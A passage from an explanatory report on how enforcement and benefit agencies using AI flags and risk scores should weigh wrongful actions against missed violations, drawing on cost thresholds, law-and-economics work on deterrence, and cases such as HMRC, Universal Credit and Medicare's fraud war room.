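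Flags that reviewers dismissed are easier to check, because the agency already has the files. If the regulator fully investigated 400 of its 4,060 dismissed cases, using evidence that the first reviewers didn't have, it would find about 14 violators. It could then estimate that between roughly 80 and 240 violators had been wrongly cleared in total (the true figure is 140), which would be enough to tell whether its reviewers were being too lenient. The checks should also include some confirmed cases, so that the second investigator can't assume that the first reviewer dismissed the flag. Farahat's results suggest why this blinding matters. A person's judgement of whether an advertised job was remote followed pay more closely when they could see the salary than when it was hidden, although the evidence was not conclusive.

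### Searching unflagged food-benefit cases

Chohlas-Wood's 2026 simulation estimates how much an agency might gain by searching unflagged cases as well as checking flagged ones. From October 2027, American states will have to pay part of their food-benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or higher, which could cost some states more than a billion dollars a year. Marketplace reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find errors before benefits go out. The error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, and many of the errors are officials' mistakes, so most of the lessons concern missed errors in general.

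The simulation compares two kinds of tool. In the first, a language model reads each case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the second, a machine-learning model gives each case a risk score, and reviewers search the riskiest cases without knowing what might be wrong. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the AI flags alone brought 19 below the threshold and the risk scores alone brought 25. Combining the two, with reviewers checking all the AI flags first and then using the risk scores to search unflagged cases, brought 26 below it. Where risk scores alone and the combination both reached the target, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

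The AI flags were not enough to reach the 6% target error rate in Massachusetts because the simulation assumes that some errors, such as income from an undisclosed job, leave no trace in the file. Extra time did not help, because reviewers ran out of flags to check. In California, where more of the errors were visible, reviewers reached the target quickly.

This limit exists because reviewing flagged cases can't catch a larger share of errors than the tool flags. The simulated AI flags 80% of the visible errors, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check, so together they correct 64% of the visible errors. A state would need to remove 40% of its errors to cut its error rate from 10% to 6%. It could do that with flags alone only if at least 62.5% of its errors, measured in dollars, were visible in the files.

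Chohlas-Wood assumed, and did not measure in a real system, the AI's 80% detection rate, the share of its flags that are correct (also 80%) and the reviewers' 80% success rate. The result for AI flags alone also depends on which kinds of error the AI can detect. Under narrower and broader assumptions about this, AI flags alone brought 14 to 27 jurisdictions below 6%, while the combination brought 25 to 27 below it.

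Another assumption favours the searches of unflagged cases. When reviewers check one part of a file, such as earned income, the simulation gives them a 50% chance of correcting every error in it, including income that the applicant never reported. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a file might do much worse, because neither a person nor the AI can see an undisclosed job in it. Finding the job would probably take a call to an employer or a search of wage records. The extra jurisdictions therefore show what searches could achieve if reviewers had a way to find such income.

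States could replace some of these assumptions with measurements, because they already run random quality-control audits. A state could run its AI tool on the audited households' original files without showing the auditors the results. If the auditors found errors in 200 cases and the tool flagged the error in 110 of them, its sensitivity would be about 55%, give or take seven points. The auditors' notes on the causes would also show how many of the other 90 errors involved income that nobody had reported.

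## How should wrongful actions be weighed against missed violations?

Most ways of catching more violators also put more people who complied through a review, and some of them are wrongly penalized. An agency therefore has to decide how many wrongful actions it would accept to avoid one missed violation. Any threshold it sets implies such a number, though few agencies publish one.

### The cost rule

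Let *C*<sub>w</sub> be the cost of a wrongful action and *C*<sub>m</sub> the cost of a missed violation, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the chance that a firm is in violation is *p*, acting against it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>w</sub>, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>m</sub>. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C*<sub>w</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>w</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>)

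The formula has the same form as the one for a reviewer who only wants to avoid blame, but it counts the harm to everyone affected. If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should act when the probability of a violation is above 50%. If a wrongful action is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 67%. The old maxim that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers gives a threshold of 91%, if it is taken to mean that a wrongful action is ten times as bad.

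The threshold of proof for acting on a flagged case should depend only on how harmful a wrongful action is relative to a missed violation. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same. Courts often justify strict proof in criminal cases by pointing to the high stakes, but Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse.

The ratio can differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudster gains it $20, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of it. On those figures the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, so it will refuse many large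 payments that are probably honest.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, which means that of all the firms given a 30% chance of being in violation, about 30% really are. Many scores aren't calibrated. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier usually ranks cases in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. An agency that treated such scores as true probabilities could act against firms it believed were 95% likely to be in violation when the true figure was 70%. Checking the scores against past records won't reveal the problem if, as in Chicago, the records partly reflect who did the inspecting.

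The agency also has to measure the harm from wrongful actions and missed violations against the same baseline. If it counts every stopped payment as a saving, it will count money it owed eligible families as a gain.

Even with the imaginary regulator's skilled reviewer, just 56% of confirmed firms are violators. Under the rule, penalising all of them is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful action is less than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed violation. A regulator that thought wrongful actions were twice as bad would have to gather more evidence first, or penalise only the firms with the strongest cases against them.

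### Why flagging needs less evidence than acting

A flag that leads only to a review needs less evidence than a penalty does, and a method from medicine shows how much less. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for a patient's probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold and treats without further testing above the higher one. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

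Medical Algorithms' *Testing and test treatment thresholds* gives a formula for the lower threshold, based on the test's accuracy and the benefit and risk of treatment. In enforcement terms, with *r* again the share of true flags that a reviewer confirms and *w* the share of false ones, it becomes

flagging threshold = *w* × *C*<sub>w</sub> ÷ (*w* × *C*<sub>w</sub> + *r* × *C*<sub>m</sub>)

This leaves out the cost of the review itself. If the two errors are equally bad, the results are as follows.

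| Reviewer | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Flag when the chance of a violation is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Skilled reviewer in the running example | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Same reviewer with better evidence | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The first two reviewers give the agency no reason to flag cases below 50%, the point at which it could justify acting without them. A lower threshold is justified only if the reviewer can tell violators from compliant firms and the burden of each review is small compared with the harm from an error. If that burden is a twentieth of the harm, the threshold for the skilled reviewer rises from 18% to 23%.

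With the skilled reviewer, and again ignoring the cost of review, the upper threshold would be 89%. An enforcement agency shouldn't penalise firms above that threshold without a review, even though a doctor might reasonably treat a patient without a test at the same probability. Up to 11% of the penalised firms would be innocent, and nobody would be checking whether the score was still calibrated.

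Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, finds exceptions to the common belief that the early stages of a legal process should always be easier to pass than later ones. If officials at a later stage let too many weak cases through, the earlier stage may need to be stricter to compensate. A stricter early stage can also be justified when later officials are very strict, because most of the effort spent on cases they eventually drop is wasted. An agency whose reviewers confirm nearly all flagged cases, or dismiss nearly all of them, should therefore be wary of flagging more.

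### The break-even point for the imaginary regulator

The lower threshold would add 7,160 files, but only about 4% of them concern violators, far below the 18% needed to justify the change if the two errors are equally bad. The change would lead to 1,372 more wrongful actions and 270 fewer missed violations, so it is justified only if one missed violation is worse than about five wrongful actions.

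Reviewers' time and the burden on compliant firms raise that figure. Suppose a wrongful action does $2,000 of harm, a reviewer costs $50 an hour, and answering the reviewer's questions costs each compliant firm $200.

| What the lower threshold adds | Total cost | Cost per missed violation avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1,372 wrongful actions | $2,744,000 | $10,200 |
| 7,160 hours of review | $358,000 | $1,300 |
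| 6,860 compliant firms answering questions | $1,372,000 | $5,100 |
| Total | $4,474,000 | $16,600 |

If the average missed violation did $12,000 of harm, a regulator that counted only wrongful actions and its own staff time would lower the threshold, because those costs come to $11,500. A regulator that also counted the firms' time would not lower it all the way, but might lower it partway, since the newly flagged firms closest to the original threshold are the most likely to be violators.

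The same calculation works for a real programme if the counts are available. HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout wrongly suspended payments to about 14,400 families and found about 9,300 ineligible claimants. The rollout was worthwhile only if missing an ineligible claim was at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful suspension. Counting staff time and the claims that a gentler procedure would have caught anyway would raise this threshold.

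### The burden on people who are cleared

The $200 in the example stands for hours spent finding documents, an accountant's fee or a month of worry. In some cases the harm is far greater. Kaplow, writing in 2013 about police and prosecutors, notes that a continued investigation can ruin someone's life or destroy a company's value even when there is no case to answer.

Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab put the share of Universal Credit reviews that find a payment error at 21%. They also questioned whether reviews on this scale cause needless stress to people whose claims are correct, IBTimes UK reported. If each person with a correct claim spent five hours on a review, that would add up to almost 19 hours for every error found. The department's figure of £1.7 billion saved doesn't include that time.

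The same people may also bear the burden repeatedly. The regulator's tool flags 5% of compliant firms. If it picked that 5% at random each year, about 40% of compliant firms would go through at least one needless review in ten years, and few would go through more than two. If the tool used the same features every year and the firms didn't change, the same 5% would go through ten. The average number of reviews per firm is the same in both cases, but a tenth review probably does more harm than a first, especially if the owner cannot find out what keeps causing the flag. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department says it must keep some of the new model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

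A review that clears people from the agency's own records, as HMRC's early payroll check did, need not burden them at all.

### What deters people from breaking the rules?

The cost rule treats the number of violators as fixed. Law and economics, which studies how legal rules affect behaviour, starts from the idea that people choose whether to comply. Someone who might break a rule compares the expected penalty for violating with the expected penalty for complying, which is above zero if the agency makes mistakes. Only the difference gives them a reason to comply. If *F* is the penalty, *q*<sub>v</sub> the chance that a violator receives it and *q*<sub>c</sub> the chance that a compliant party does, a firm that cares only about money will violate when its gain from doing so is more than

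(*q*<sub>v</sub> − *q*<sub>c</sub>) × *F*

A missed violation lowers the first chance and a wrongful action raises the second, so both errors weaken deterrence. In the running example, with a penalty of $50,000, the figures are:

| Arrangement | Violators penalised | Compliant firms penalised | Gap | Firms comply if violating would gain them less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no review | 70% | 5% | 65 points | $32,500 |
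| Original threshold, skilled reviewer | 63% | 1% | 62 points | $31,000 |
| Original threshold, perfect reviewer | 70% | 0% | 70 points | $35,000 |
| Lower threshold, skilled reviewer | 76.5% | 2.4% | 74.1 points | $37,050 |

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) say that most people, themselves included, think it worse to punish the innocent than to acquit the guilty. But in the standard theory, for which they cite Polinsky and Shavell, the two errors harm deterrence equally. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, a working-paper version of their study, they add that under this theory a judge who cared only about deterrence should be indifferent between one more wrongful conviction and one more wrongful acquittal.

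That equality applies to a person's chance of each error, not to the number of errors in a population where most people comply. One percentage point is 980 of the regulator's compliant firms but only 20 of its violators, so one missed violation narrows the gap as much as 49 wrongful penalties do. If only deterrence mattered, the regulator should lower its threshold and even dismiss its skilled reviewer. The reviewer saves 3,920 innocent firms from a penalty but lets 140 violators go, which narrows the gap from 65 points to 62. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so deterrence can't be the only thing that matters.

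Kaplow's 2012 article also considers the "chilling" of lawful activity. An honest owner may leave the business because of the risk of a wrongful penalty. Without review, an honest plating firm faces a 5% chance of losing $50,000, an expected cost of $2,500 a year. With the skilled reviewer, this falls to $500. A firm that makes $2,000 a year could survive an expected cost of $500 but not $2,500. In a benefits programme, eligible families may decide not to claim money they need because they fear an accusation. Ivan Png studied a version of this problem in 1986, examining how legal mistakes affect whether people take up an activity and how much care they take.

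The right standard of proof then depends on how many people are close to changing their minds about whether to act. Kaplow would require very strong evidence where a rule might discourage a lot of useful activity and where violations do little harm and are hard to deter. He would accept weak evidence where few honest people would be put off and where violations do great harm and are easy to deter. He acknowledges that these quantities are hard to measure, and an agency seldom has the data to tell exactly where it falls between the two extremes.

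Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard can lead to more wrongful penalties. Suppose officials investigate 100 chemical spills a year and fine the wrong firm in 5% of cases. A stricter standard cuts that rate to 3%, but firms become less careful because they are less likely to be caught, and spills rise to 200. The number of wrongly fined firms rises from five to six. He considers this result plausible in some settings but not typical.

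His argument limits where the simple cost rule applies. The rule suits decisions about what happens next, such as whether to renew a licence or keep paying a benefit, because the agency can compare the consequences directly. The main consequence of a fine for past conduct is its effect on how other people behave afterwards, which *p* doesn't measure.

### Which error is worse?

The most common reason for giving more weight to wrongful actions is that the state inflicts them. *A Public Choice Theory of Criminal Procedure* reports this as the usual defence of legal protections for people accused of crimes, whose liberty the state may take away. An agency that fines an innocent firm causes the harm itself, while the harm to neighbours from undetected pollution comes from the polluter. The firm obeyed the law and could have done nothing more to avoid the penalty.

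This argument is stronger when the victim is poor. An incorrect benefit payment of £200 is a tiny loss to each taxpayer, but a family that wrongly loses £200 may miss the rent. Officials can also abuse weak standards of proof. Kaplow notes that requiring strong evidence makes it harder for a government to use enforcement against its political opponents, and that this reason can apply to civil as well as criminal penalties.

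People who give more weight to missed violations can reply that the state also has duties to the people violators hurt. If a factory owner disables the guard on a machine and an inspector never comes, a worker may lose a hand. The worker was as innocent as a wrongly fined firm and had no more say in the outcome. An agency can refund a fine and pay compensation, but it can't restore the worker's hand. The neighbours of a firm that pours acid down the drain may not know what is making them ill, so they can't complain about the missed violation.

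In tax and benefits, the case for finding missed violations rests on the large sums lost. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports an estimate by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that fraud and error cost UK taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion a year. The government thinks data analytics could save up to £6 billion of that, or 7% to 11%, though the committee doubts that public bodies are ready to do this. Honest taxpayers must cover the loss or accept worse services. An overpayment does harm because the wrong person has the money and others may be tempted to copy them, but it doesn't destroy value the way an injury does.

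Two legal traditions may reflect this disagreement. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard of proof, used in countries such as England and the United States, could give people the best incentives. The higher standard in continental European civil-law systems makes more sense if avoiding errors also matters for its own sake.

The relative weight of wrongful actions and missed violations should differ between a child-benefit claim and a missing machine guard, and it should also depend on what the agency intends to do. If a missed safety violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful order to stop a machine for an afternoon, a 10% chance of danger justifies the order. The same chance would be far too low to justify a fine or the loss of a licence, which does much more harm to an innocent owner. An agency that can inspect quickly, or pause an activity briefly, doesn't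 have to choose between punishing on weak evidence and doing nothing. But even a short suspension of benefits may do as much damage as a fine to a family that lives on them.

### Reducing both errors

Moving a threshold only trades one type of error for the other, whereas better evidence can reduce both. Kaplow draws roughly this distinction when he says that accuracy determines the total amount of error and the standard of proof determines how it is divided between the two types.

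Suppose the regulator lowers its threshold and also gives its reviewers independent records, so that they confirm 5% of false flags instead of 20%, and still confirm 90% of true flags. Wrongful actions fall from the original 980 to 588, and missed violations fall from 740 to 470. Because both errors fall, this is an improvement regardless of which is worse. But it requires more reviewing time, which has to be funded. If each review now takes two hours, the annual total rises from 6,300 hours to 26,920.

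Better data can also raise objections. The Public Accounts Committee complains that British law doesn't let the government flag known fraudsters as an indicator in future work, and that officials can keep data from a national fraud-matching scheme for only two years. Loosening these limits would probably help officials find repeat offenders. It would also send reviewers back to people who committed fraud once and have obeyed the rules ever since, and a better hit rate wouldn't settle whether that is fair.

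The public can't judge such choices without knowing which tools are in use. By the time of the committee's report, government bodies had published 125 records on the UK's register of algorithmic tools, and only 11 mentioned fraud.

### Medicare's change of balance

FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* reports a US official's account of how her agency changed its balance between the two errors. Jeneen Iwugo is acting director of the anti-fraud centre at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people. She said that before 2025 the agency was "very conservative", and the default answer was no if an action carried any legal risk. She said it now weighs the risk against the likely gain.

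Her centre has about 500 staff and handles between 4 and 5 million claims a day, or roughly 9,000 per staff member. A fraud prevention system runs about 250 models daily to pick out the riskiest claims. Early in 2025 the agency set up a "fraud war room", in which lawyers, the inspector general's office and other staff meet for three hours twice a week to examine the highest-risk cases and decide immediately whether to stop payments. Iwugo says this saved almost $2 billion in less than a year.

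The old policy of refusing to act whenever there is any legal risk is hard to defend under the cost rule. It is like setting the threshold near 100%, which makes sense only if a wrongful action is vastly worse than a missed fraud. Medicare fraud can involve very large sums, and money sent to a sham supplier may be gone by the time investigators arrive. Concentrating lawyers' and investigators' time on the biggest cases is also a sensible use of six hours a week.

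Legal risk, however, measures the danger to the agency, and it matches the harm to a doctor or clinic only if they can sue. A small clinic that can't pay its nurses while its payments are on hold may close before it gets to court. Its patients would then lose their doctor because of a mistake about bills that weren't theirs. An agency that considers only its chances of losing a lawsuit would give these losses too little weight.

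Iwugo's figures don't show whether the new balance is better. She didn't say how many of the payments the war room stopped later proved legitimate. If a tenth of the $2 billion was money the agency owed to honest providers, the saving was $1.8 billion, and those providers went without $200 million for a time. She also said that under the present administration the agency had doubled its return to about $14 for every dollar spent fighting fraud, but that figure is for 2024, before the administration took office. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know how many providers had their payments stopped before and after it, how many of them the agency later cleared, and how long the cleared providers waited for their money.

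The war room's focus is moving to Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Clinics that depend on Medicaid may have less cash to survive a wrongful stop, and their patients may find it harder to see another doctor. A level of risk that was acceptable in Medicare could therefore be too high in Medicaid.
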